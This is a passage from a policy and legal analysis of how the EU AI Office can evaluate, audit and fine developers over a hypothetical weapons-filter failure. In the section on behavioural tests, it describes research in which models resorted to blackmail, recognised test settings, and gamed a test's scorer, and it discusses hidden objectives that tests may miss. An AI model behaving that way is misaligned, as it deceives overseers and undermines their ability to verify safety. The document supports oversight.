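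The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date fits better because Borak (2026) covered the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak says the requests covered safety, security and the training of models, but Mondaq describes two separate sets. According to Mondaq, the 30-plus companies had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues, and the Commission asked them about copyright and training data. It sent the safety questions to an undisclosed number of companies, including developers of some of the most advanced models. If Mondaq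 is right, the number of companies that had to explain their safeguards is not public.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request for some AI systems. Mondaq describes no such exemption for providers of general-purpose models, so a provider would be unwise to ignore a request because of its title.

Virkkunen said the safety questions covered the measures companies had in place, their use of outside experts to test models, and their monitoring after release. All the companies had replied by 9 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, and the AI Office was analyzing the answers. On 6 November the office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies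 had changed since. Both had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said these did not give her the full picture.

The incidents began in tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The question would not affect the version 4.2 case, because that model is on the market. The Commission does not appear to have announced any finding of a breach or evaluation of a model under its formal powers by the end of November.

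### Access to the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this to check compliance when the information from Article 91 requests is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of 60 experts who advise the Commission.

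If the developer's August test used version 4.1, the AI Office can easily meet the first ground, because no document contains results for version 4.2. A developer that had handed over the complete log of a sound test could argue that the AI Office already had enough information. The AI Office could reply that it cannot tell from a log written only by the developer whether the log is complete, or it could rely on the second ground, which does not require the documents to be insufficient.

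Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. This could keep the AI Office from testing the wrong thing, but it also gives the provider notice that testing may follow, so the AI Office should secure the configuration history before the dialogue begins.

In Article 2 of its implementing regulation, the European Commission lists the kinds of access it may request. Each would answer a different question about version 4.2:

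| Access | What the AI Office could do with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface | Send attacks as a customer would and measure how many succeed |
| Source code | Check whether the filter reads whole conversations or single messages |
| Model weights | Retrain the model not to refuse, then see what the filter stops on its own |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check whether every server runs the filter that the developer named |
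| The system's internal state during use | See the risk score behind each decision and how close it came to the cut-off |

Access can include everything the provider's own employees can reach, and more. It must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could object to handing over weights if the AI Office only wanted to measure a success rate through the customer interface. The Commission's decision has to specify the means of access, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set a minimum speed. If the developer allowed only 100 messages a day, for example, a test of 1,000 attempts with 20 messages each would take 200 days.

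The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record its tests, as far as needed to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise the provider could see the attacks and train the filter to block them before the test ended. But this also removes the second record that could confirm the AI Office's account, so the AI Office would have to keep a complete log itself and deposit checkpoints with a third party.

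Switching off logs may also disable a safeguard. If the developer suspends accounts after ten blocked weapons requests, its system has to count those requests, so a test without logs would measure only the filter. The AI Office could test the account monitoring too by repeating part of the test through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer which ones.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. Under Article 3, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, and whether the Commission has appointed the expert before. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout.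 The provider can submit reasoned objections to the choice of expert.

The regulation treats these as factors to weigh, so it does not automatically exclude an expert who has worked for a developer. The Commission may dismiss an expert because of a provider's objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. This standard prevents a developer from delaying a test with a series of weak complaints.

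### Six successes in 200 attempts

Suppose that in December 2026 independent experts test the September configuration of version 4.2 for the AI Office. They use new requests and the same interface that customers use. Of their 200 attempts, 6 succeed, a rate of 3% (95% confidence interval about 1.1% to 6.4%).

The whole interval lies above 1%, so the result narrowly contradicts the developer's claim to stop at least 99 in 100 attempts. If a filter let through exactly 1% of attempts, six or more would succeed in about 1.6% of such tests. The outside tester succeeded in 12 of 200 attempts, and chance could explain the difference between the two results.

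The result is sensitive to grading. If the developer shows that one of the six answers was harmless, five successes remain, and a filter with a true rate of 1% would do at least that badly about 5% of the time. With four successes, the figure rises to 14%. The AI Office should therefore have at least two experts grade each of the six answers without knowing each other's grades.

A test of 200 attempts can contradict the claim but cannot support it, because even if the filter had blocked all 200, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The 1,000-attempt test outlined earlier could either support or contradict the claim. If the true rate is near 3%, about 30 attempts should succeed, almost twice the 16 needed to contradict the claim. The AI Office should run that test separately, without adding the 200 attempts to it.

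The developer could also raise objections that have nothing to do with chance:

- It may have counted messages instead of attempts. If the 200 attempts took 2,000 messages, six failures amount to 0.3%. But the announcement promised to stop "attempts to get help with a weapon", which most readers would not take to mean single messages.
- The experts may have used attacks that nobody knew on 1 September. The AI Office can check when each method became public. If three of the six successes relied on later methods, only three would count against the September claim, which is too few to contradict it.
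- The experts may have known too much. A team that has read the filter's source code can design attacks that customers could not. The AI Office can avoid this objection by using one team to measure the success rate and another to examine the code.
- The test may have left out account monitoring. This is a weak defense of the number, because the announcement was about the filter, but it matters to whether the developer's safeguards as a whole were adequate.

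The test has no bearing on whether the developer read the August warning or whether a rival had a better filter.

### What auditors can establish

An auditor examines the company as well as its model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent outsiders verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions:

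| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through an interface, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Obvious failures of safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; samples of test logs, decision records and past incidents; interviews | Carelessness; a developer's selection of its best results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
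| 3, high | Several years; all models, staff and relevant internal messages | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections and checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when they wrote in January 2026. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

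For version 4.2, a level 1 audit might confirm that the filter fails too often, but the auditors would have to trust much of what the developer told them about August. Level 2 auditors would repeat a sample of the developer's evaluations and check that the model they examined was the one customers used. They would have a good chance of finding an unreported July test that went badly, if their sample covered it.

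Article 92 can give the AI Office access to weights and infrastructure, as at level 3. But an evaluation lasting a few weeks would not provide level 3 confidence, because the auditor would not have observed how the company makes decisions over several years.

An internal audit could put older and more detailed records before the regulator. Internal auditors work for the company and report to its board. The Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for providing assurance about how they manage systemic risk, and Gomez and colleagues suggest an internal audit function as one way to do this. They list examples of evidence for each stage of a model's life and pair each with a check. The most useful ones for version 4.2 are:

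| Evidence | Suggested check | Use in the version 4.2 case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Find a decision that the framework stopped or changed | Shows whether the framework ever affected a release |
| Board and risk committee minutes | Look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved concerns | Could show who discussed the August warning |
| Saved model weights | Compare the fingerprint of the tested version with that of the released one | Reveals that the August test used version 4.1 |
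| Unredacted red-team reports | Check whether repairs fixed the cause or only blocked particular prompts | Tests the developer's claim to have fixed the weakness |
| Usage and security logs | Investigate attacks that the safeguards blocked | Shows how real attackers approached the filter |

At level 2, Brundage and colleagues would give outside auditors samples of testing logs, while Gomez and colleagues would give internal auditors the raw logs of red-team exercises. Internal auditors can also start before a dispute and return every quarter. In an invented example from Gomez and colleagues, a company had deleted conversation data under its normal retention rules before anyone investigated an incident. An auditor who found that problem earlier could have saved the records that a regulator later needed.

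The AI Office would give more weight to an outside auditor's report than to an internal one, since internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs. It should still request internal audit reports under Article 91 and use them to decide what to test. An internal report that criticized the filter before the dispute would be especially persuasive, because the company had no reason to exaggerate its own failings.

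### What tests of behavior cannot prove

Some laws and safety frameworks call for more than a success rate. They want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or will not escape human control, which Seth and Sankarapu, as mentioned earlier, think tests of behavior cannot provide. Their argument is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds of a hidden objective after testing = odds before testing × (chance of a clean record with a hidden objective ÷ chance of a clean record without one)

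If a model with a hidden objective recognizes every test, and the tests raise no false alarms, then models with and without a hidden objective both have a 100% chance of passing. Dividing one chance by the other gives 1, so even a thousand clean tests leave the odds of a hidden objective unchanged. Harder tests do not help if the model recognizes them too.

Models can recognize at least some tests. Seth and Sankarapu cite an October 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues in which models from several developers engaged in acts such as blackmail when their goals conflicted with their instructions or circumstances. The models also distinguished test settings from real deployment. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to fool the scorer of a test they knew about, which is different from hiding an objective. Still, a test that relies on models not studying its scorer is poorly suited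 to models that do.

A model may not recognize every test, in which case a clean record is some evidence against a hidden objective. Suppose a model with a hidden objective recognizes 90% of tests and misbehaves in one in ten of the others. It would get through 300 independent tests without misbehaving only about 5% of the time, so a clean record would cut the odds of a hidden objective about twentyfold. That calculation fails if the tests share a feature, such as an unusually tidy set of files, that lets the model recognize them all.

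Another reply is that developers in aviation and medicine also rely on tests combined with a structured argument for safety. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers in those fields understand much better how their products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what can happen. A third reply is to build safeguards that work whatever the model's objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls are useful but point out that the controls cannot establish what those objectives are.

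For most disputes over safeguards, this third reply is enough. The AI Office does not need to know version 4.2's goals to test whether a separate filter blocks weapons instructions. It can use the model's weights to train away its refusals, then test the filter on a model that no longer refuses. If the developer relies on the model's own refusals, however, it matters whether the model recognizes the official test, because a model that refused more often during that test would make the 3% failure rate an underestimate.

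Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine what happens inside a model as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple program that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In work they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive answer it caught. They also propose disabling parts of the model to see whether its refusals depend on them, and comparing the model before and after safety training.

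These methods could produce a new kind of false confidence, since a probe may find a pattern that has little to do with the behavior in question. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They would require all three methods to agree, and they suggest a voluntary trial before any legal requirement. If the trial fails, they would have governments ask developers to prove less.

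Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws and other governance instruments and concluded that independent evaluators generally lacked the access they would need to verify the most demanding claims. They checked the original legal text for only four of the 21, though these included Article 55 of the AI Act and California's SB 53. Their paper also predates the July 2026 implementing regulation, which lets the Commission request model weights and inspect a system's internal state. The EU regulator can now legally obtain much of the access they found missing, but it still needs reliable methods and people who can use them.

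### Who does the work, and who pays

The AI Office is still building its capacity. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the European Commission has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including evaluating agents. The Commission is also developing its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But a report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

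The AI Office could run a 200-attempt test with a small team, but a broad audit of every leading developer would be much more expensive. At $1 million each, level 2 audits of 15 providers would cost at least $15 million a year. The AI Office would do better to run short tests itself and commission longer audits when a dispute or serious incident justifies the cost.

Many of the people with the right skills already work with developers. OpenAI has signed agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, which is far more access than most outsiders have had. But OpenAI agreed the terms with each evaluator, and it described its own researchers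 as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

An auditor who depends on a developer for future contracts or access has a reason to soften criticism, even if nobody asks them to. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. At level 3 and above, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, modeled on the US body that oversees auditors of public companies.

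An audit can still have value when the developer pays for it. Companies pay their financial auditors too, and an auditor with many clients can afford to lose one. Developers may also be the only source of funding at first. The risk that an auditor will favor its client is greater in AI because there are few large developers, and losing one could cost a small evaluator much of its income.

Some American states are also turning to outside auditors. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, and California plans to create a registry of auditors. A requirement creates demand for audits, and a registry can make qualified auditors easier to find, but neither makes an auditor independent if the developer can still choose the auditor, set the fee and decide whether to rehire the firm.

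For version 4.2, the AI Office could choose the experts itself and pay them from public funds. If it excluded everyone who had worked for any AI developer in the past year, it might have few experienced candidates left. As a compromise, Article 3 allows the AI Office to appoint a team that had worked for another developer, provided the team disclosed the connection, and have a second team with no such ties grade the answers.

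## Confidential records and the developer's right to answer the case

If the tests persuade the AI Office that version 4.2 fell short of what the developer claimed, the European Commission still has to send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply before imposing a fine. The developer needs to see the evidence to reply properly, but some of that evidence belongs to its competitors, and some could help people build weapons.

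### Four reasons to keep a record secret

| Reason | Example from the version 4.2 file | Who a leak would hurt | Suitable handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The design of a competitor's filter | The competitor | Outside lawyers and experts may read it, but the developer's staff may not |
| Help for attackers | Prompts that got through, and the model's answers | The public | Few copies, which people read in a secure room |
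| Personal data | A conversation in which a user describes an illness | The user | Codes instead of names, and no irrelevant passages |
| National security | Classified test questions from a government laboratory | A state | Readers with security clearance, and a note telling everyone else what is missing |

Some reasons for keeping records confidential last longer than others. A filter design from 2026 may be worth little to competitors by 2029, and a jailbreak becomes harmless once every developer has blocked it, but instructions for making a nerve agent stay dangerous.

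A single transcript can contain an attack, a user's name and the filter's secret risk score. A developer should therefore justify each passage it withholds. If it withheld the whole transcript to protect the score, nobody could check whether the model's answer was harmful. Nor should a developer withhold a result because it is embarrassing. The tester's 12 successes in 200 attempts may damage the developer's reputation, but no competitor could copy anything from that number.

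Privacy law still applies when the AI Office makes a request. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the Act with its latest amendments, includes the rule that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act.

Attack material can also be difficult to submit. Article 14 of the European Commission's implementing regulation treats a digital document as not received if it contains malware, and the attack log in a dispute over a hacking safeguard may contain a lot of it. The Commission has to tell the sender and allow time to fix the problem, but a developer should settle how to deliver such a log well before the deadline.

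### From preliminary findings to the developer's answer

The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Articles 7 and 8 set out the procedure:

1. The Commission notifies the developer of its preliminary findings. Until then, the developer has no access to the file.
2. If the developer asks for access, the Commission gives it every document mentioned in the findings, without the confidential passages.
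3. The developer hires a small team of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts and gives the Commission their names. They may read the whole file without redactions, on terms set by the Commission, either electronically or at its offices.
4. Within a week of getting access, the outside team can ask for a non-confidential version of any document that the developer has not yet received. It can also ask the Commission to admit more outside advisers. The Commission agrees only in exceptional cases, when the developer could not otherwise defend itself properly.
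5. The developer sends its written observations and supporting evidence. The Commission sets the deadline, which must be at least 21 days, and may ignore anything that arrives late.

The March 2026 draft would have allowed a deadline of only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The observations may run to 50 pages, enough for nearly 40,000 words. Annexes don't count toward the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The developer of version 4.2 could use an annex for a new grading of every disputed answer, but not for its legal arguments.

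Time is likely to be a bigger problem than space. Suppose the Commission sends its findings on 5 April 2027 and sets the shortest possible deadline of 21 days, which would run from 6 April to 26 April. The outside team can't start reading the unredacted file until the Commission has issued its terms, which might take a week. If the file includes 1,000 attack transcripts and each takes ten minutes to read, four experts would need a full working week for the transcripts alone.

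The regulation doesn't tie the 21-day deadline to the day the outside team gets access. But the Commission can set a longer deadline, or extend it if the developer asks in time and gives good reasons. Counting the 21 days from the day of access would be sensible, because a short delay does less harm than a ruling that a court later overturns.

The outside team may not reveal what it reads to anyone who has not signed the terms, including the developer's managers. It may use the documents only in this case and in related proceedings under the AI Act. Its members can't be employees of the developer when the Commission sets the terms. If they join the developer or one of its competitors during the investigation or the three years after it, they must report the move and give assurances that they no longer have access to the documents.

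This rule would allow an engineer who read the design of a competitor's filter in April 2027 to build filters for the developer a year later. A lawyer who remembers how the filter works can do little with the knowledge, but an engineer could use it in that work. The competitor could reasonably ask the Commission to have technical experts promise not to work on similar filters for a few years.

### Lessons from the Digital Markets Act

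The EU adopted a very similar arrangement for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest online platforms, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/814* (2023). Linklaters' *DMA Insight 6 the final implementing regulation has been adopted* explains that companies receive non-confidential versions of documents, while their outside advisers can normally see the complete file. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The First Implementing Regulation of the DMA* (2023) argues that the DMA rules reconcile speed with the company's rights of defense.

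While the Commission was drafting those rules, the consumer organization BEUC wrote in its *Input on the draft DMA Implementing Regulation* (2023) that companies sometimes make confidentiality claims strategically, and that such claims had slowed antitrust cases and prolonged the harm to consumers. Giving outside advisers the complete file reduces the delay, because they can start work while companies are still arguing over redactions, but the accused company can't fully follow its own defense.

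Under Article 9 of the AI regulation, the Commission can respond to excessive confidentiality claims by requiring a company to mark what is secret, justify each claim document by document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every passage it removed. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A company that marks a whole file confidential therefore risks losing protection even for the pages that deserve it.

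The Commission can reject a company's confidentiality claim, or decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. The company then has a week to object. If it does, the Commission must give its reasons in a decision and wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

### When the proof is in a competitor's file

Suppose the best evidence against the "state of the art" claim is in a competitor's Model Report, which describes a filter the competitor has used since May 2026. The AI Office's experts test that filter and the developer's own on version 4.2, using the same 1,000 attempts. The developer's filter lets through 30 and the competitor's 8, and both block the same share of harmless requests.

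The report's legal position is less clear because the AI Office received it before the dispute began. Article 9 protects information that the Commission obtained for the purposes of opened proceedings, which may not include a routine Model Report. The AI Office could avoid the question by opening proceedings and then asking the competitor to supply the relevant pages again. If the competitor does so voluntarily, it agrees that the Commission may grant access to them under Article 8. If it refuses, the AI Office may have trouble insisting, because its power to request information under Article 91 of the AI Act is meant for checking the compliance of the provider that receives the request.

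| Reader | What they may see |
|---|---|
| AI Office | The full report and all test results |
| Developer's outside team | The same, unless the Commission makes an exception |
| Developer's managers and engineers | A version without the competitor's secrets |
| Outside tester who made the accusation | Nothing from the file; only what the Commission publishes |

The redacted version has to tell the developer enough to dispute the finding. The developer needs to know that the competitor's filter was in commercial use from May 2026, that it reads whole conversations, how the experts ran the comparison, and that the result was 8 against 30. Saying only that evidence in the file shows a better filter existed would not be enough. The competitor can remove its name and the filter's design, although the developer may guess the name because there are few leading companies.

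With this information, the developer can challenge the test. Its outside experts can also check the competitor's deployment logs, the cut-offs of both filters and the grading. But the experts can't ask the developer's engineers whether they could have built the same filter, because the question would reveal its design. The experts could ask in advance about the developer's servers, speed requirements and languages, and then judge for themselves whether the engineers could have built it. The developer would have to trust that the experts had understood its systems.

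The AI Office could also let the developer write some of the test attacks and harmless requests. The office's experts would run them on both filters and report the totals. The results might show, for example, that the competitor's filter blocks too many long medical conversations. Articles 7 to 9 don't mention such a test, but they don't appear to rule it out. The sealed hardware described earlier could keep each company's filter hidden from the other.

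The rest of the file may help the developer. For example, it might contain test results for eight other filters, six of which did worse than the developer's. The outside team can see these results even if the preliminary findings don't mention them. The team could use them to argue that the developer followed best practice, even if its filter was not state of the art. To show the documents to the developer, the team would have to request non-confidential versions within the week allowed.

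That request would not help the outside team with the competitor's report, because it covers only documents the developer has not yet received, and the developer already has a redacted copy. If the redactions remove too much, the team would have to persuade the Commission to reject the competitor's claims under Article 9.

In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside team. It must first find that the harm disclosure would likely cause the company that supplied the document outweighs the document's importance for the defense. The competitor might ask the Commission to withhold its filter's design. This is harder to justify the more the case depends on the design, because the design is then more important for the defense.

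If nobody on the developer's side can examine the design, the AI Office should not base a finding on it, and may not need to. The comparison of 8 with 30 shows that the competitor's filter stopped more attacks, and nobody has to know how the filter works to check that. The design matters mainly for deciding whether the developer could have built something similar. The AI Office could leave that question open and rule only on whether the claim was true.

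### Redactions in the EU, California and New York

Measure 7.7 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, except for redactions required by national security laws that apply to them. They can't remove trade secrets from this copy. The redaction rules in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, have almost the same wording and concern the documents that developers publish.

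| Document | What the developer may remove | Must it explain what it removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report for the AI Office | Only what national security law requires | Measure 7.7 does not require it |
| Public summary under the Code | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | Measure 10.2 does not require it |
| Safety documents published under the two state laws | What it must remove to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows |

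A good explanation of a redaction under the state laws might read, "We removed the three types of request on which the filter failed most often, because attackers could use them." Readers would learn that the weaknesses exist without learning how to exploit them. Developers must keep the unredacted text, but the redaction rules don't require them to send it to the state.

An unjustified redaction could arguably make a document non-compliant. Davis Polk (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation in California. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

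The AI Office therefore starts with more information than either state, but the European public may get less. Under the Code, signatories publish a summary only if, and only to the extent that, it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and readers may not be able to tell that a passage is missing. The AI Office could ask signatories to mark and explain what they remove, as the two states do.

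The AI Office should ask for the same explanation when a signatory relies on the national security exception, which could easily matter for a weapons filter. Suppose 40 of the 300 requests in the developer's test came from an American government laboratory and are classified. The AI Office would see 260 attempts, none of which succeeded. The upper confidence bound on the failure rate would rise from about 1% to just over 1.1%, so the visible results would no longer support the developer's claim. The AI Office should ask which law required the removal and how many attempts it affected, then test similar requests itself.

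In California and New York, incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use are exempt from public records laws. California also exempts reports from employees who raise safety concerns. Each state will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming companies, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Under New York's amendment, the law's transparency and reporting sections no longer require developers to record tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

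### How much of the ruling to publish

The implementing regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish its decision on version 4.2. But it lets the Commission ask companies to mark business secrets in a decision, which suggests that the drafters expected outsiders to read some decisions.

Publishing the reasons would let outsiders look for mistakes. If the AI Office released the test protocol and the two totals, 30 and 8, a statistician could confirm that equally good filters would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Other developers would learn what the AI Office considered state of the art in September 2026 and could improve their own filters.

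People harmed by the model may also need the evidence. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Transparency Unveiled* (2024) criticizes the DMA because outsiders harmed by a violation have no right to see the file, which makes it harder for them to sue for damages or challenge the Commission's decisions. The AI regulation also gives access only to the accused provider. A company that builds products on version 4.2 is in a slightly better position than the outside tester because, if its complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must hear its views before closing them without a fine.

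Asking for documents under the EU's general transparency law may not help. Edward Batchelor used that law to request internal Commission documents about how the DMA applied to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court dismissed his challenge, according to LexisNexis. The case concerned internal documents, so it doesn't settle whether the Commission could refuse to release a test protocol.

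There are good reasons to withhold some details. A table of failures by language or type of weapon would show attackers where to start. A competitor that found its filter's design in a public ruling might write as little as possible in its next Model Report, which would leave the AI Office with weaker evidence in later cases.

The AI Office could publish more without helping attackers by following a practice from software security. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and publish the details after a repair or a fixed period, often 90 days. The AI Office could publish its finding, the protocol and the totals immediately, and release the breakdown by language and topic after the developer has repaired the filter.

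This practice needs two changes for AI models. Attacks on one model often work on others, so the AI Office should warn other providers and give them time to repair their filters too. It should never publish answers that would help someone build a weapon, because those answers remain dangerous after the filter is repaired.

The AI Office could follow the American rule for everything else it withholds and state what it removed and why. It could also let a few independent researchers read the complete ruling, under terms like those for the developer's outside team, and report publicly whether the evidence in the redacted passages supports the result.

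## Who must prove what, and to what standard

Some questions about version 4.2 may still be open after the developer's outside team has read the file and replied. Two experts may disagree over whether an answer would have helped anyone build a weapon, or a log may be missing for the relevant hours. The AI Office must still decide, and the rules on proof determine which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question.

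### The burden and the standard

Suppose a landlord says a tenant broke a window, and the tenant blames a storm. If the landlord has the burden of proof and the evidence is evenly balanced, he loses. The standard of proof sets how convincing his evidence must be. In most civil disputes, a claim only has to be more likely true than false, so a court that thought it 70% likely that the tenant broke the window would make her pay. The same evidence would not be enough to convict her of a crime.

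Lawyers also use "burden" for the task of producing evidence. The European Union's *The Standard and the Burden of Proof in Competition Law Cases* (2024), a note for an OECD meeting, distinguishes this evidential burden, which can move between the sides, from the legal burden, which stays with one side throughout a case. If the landlord produces a photo of the tenant throwing a ball at the window, she has to explain it or she will probably lose, even though the landlord still has the legal burden.

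Standards differ partly because mistakes have different costs. If only costs mattered, a regulator should act once the probability of a breach passed this threshold:

threshold = cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

Suppose a temporary order to tighten a filter would cost an innocent developer €1 million in lost business, while leaving a bad filter in place would cost the public an expected €9 million. The order then has the lower expected cost if the probability that the filter is bad is above 10%. EU law contains no such formula, and courts require stronger evidence before they allow a punishment, because punishing an innocent company is unfair as well as expensive.

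### What the Commission must show for each decision

Three sets of rules apply to version 4.2. Article 5(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation covers interim orders. The Commission's *Article 93* covers orders to improve safeguards, and its *Article 101* covers fines.

| Decision | What the Commission must show | Intent or negligence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim order, before proceedings open | A prima facie infringement, and urgency due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest | No |
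| Order to reduce a systemic risk | A "serious and substantiated concern" of such a risk at EU level, arising from an official evaluation of the model | No |
| Fine for breaking the AI Act | An infringement | Yes |
| Fine over an information request | That the provider failed to comply, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Yes |

A prima facie finding means that the evidence would establish a breach if the developer had no good answer to it. The Commission can make this finding without waiting for the answer. An interim order can go as far as keeping a model off the market, but even when the possible harm is terrible, the Commission still needs a prima facie finding based on some evidence of an infringement.

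The Commission "requests" measures under Article 93, but a provider that does not comply risks a fine. Because the concern must come from an evaluation under Article 92, an outside tester's report cannot by itself support an order to fix the filter. Article 93 also lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model where "necessary and appropriate", and that provision does not mention an evaluation. It would be odd if removing a model took less evidence than adjusting its filter, so the Commission would be wise to run an evaluation first in both cases. The developer can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding without either side having to prove how well the filter worked in September.

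To fine a developer that announced a false number, the Commission would have to show that the developer's safeguards fell short of what the AI Act requires. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, but it sets no maximum failure rate. Proof that the filter let through 3% of attempts would show that the announcement was wrong, but would not be enough for a fine.

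### Competition cases as a guide

The closest precedents for such fines come from competition law, because the Commission could not use its enforcement powers over AI models until 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In cases about cartels and abuse of market power, the EU courts require "sufficiently serious, precise and consistent evidence" that, taken as a whole, gives them a firm conviction that the infringement happened. The European Union acknowledges in its note that this standard is hard to express as a probability, and no rule specifies how strong the conviction must be.

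To block a proposed merger, the European Commission only has to show that harm to competition is more likely than not. In 2020 the EU's General Court demanded a "strong probability" of harm in a case about a British telecoms merger. The Court of Justice rejected that standard in 2023, partly because merger reviews involve predictions, which nobody can prove as firmly as past events.

A dispute over a broken seal shows how the burden of proof works. In May 2006, European Commission inspectors locked documents in a room at the energy company E.ON Energie in Munich and sealed the door overnight. The next morning the seal had moved about 2 mm and showed the word "VOID", which appears when someone peels the seal off. The Commission fined the company €38 million. E.ON Energie argued that the seal was past its shelf life and that a cleaning product might have affected it, and supplied three expert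 opinions.

In *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the Commission has to prove an infringement and that any remaining doubt benefits the company. But once the Commission has evidence that is sufficient in principle, a company that claims something made it unreliable has to prove that this happened and that it weakens the evidence. If the Commission has only inferred the infringement from circumstances, the company just has to offer a plausible alternative explanation.

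Both rules could matter for version 4.2. If the official test log identifies the filter's digest and settings, the developer would have to prove any claim that the experts attacked an older configuration, for instance with its configuration history. The AI Office might also infer that the developer knew about the weakness because the developer retrained the filter on 12 August, a day after the tester's warning. That inference fails if a schedule from June already listed the retraining, since the developer then has a plausible innocent explanation.

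The Court of Justice of the European Union made an exception for cases where the Commission's own conduct prevents a company from providing proof. If the AI Office requires a developer to switch off logging during an official test, the developer could later say that only those logs would have shown which filter the experts reached. The AI Office therefore has to include the configuration in its record of the test.

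These rules will probably carry over to fines under the AI Act. Like the competition rules, Article 101 of the Act requires intent or negligence, ties the maximum fine to turnover, and gives the Court of Justice unlimited power to cancel, reduce or increase the fine. And the E.ON judgment relied on the presumption of innocence, which is a general principle of EU law.

They are less likely to carry over to orders under Article 93, which, like merger decisions, concern future risk. The Commission could reasonably argue that it must firmly prove which filter was running, but only has to show that further misuse is likely. It is also uncertain how closely judges would check the Commission's technical reasoning. In competition cases, judges review facts thoroughly, and on complex economic questions they have moved away from looking only for obvious errors, at least in cases about dominant companies.

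In its note, the European Union warns that demanding more and more evidence can lead to too little enforcement. This is an enforcer's view, but the concern is fair for AI. If every fine required tests of every language, topic and configuration, a developer could outlast the investigation by releasing new versions.

### Intent and negligence

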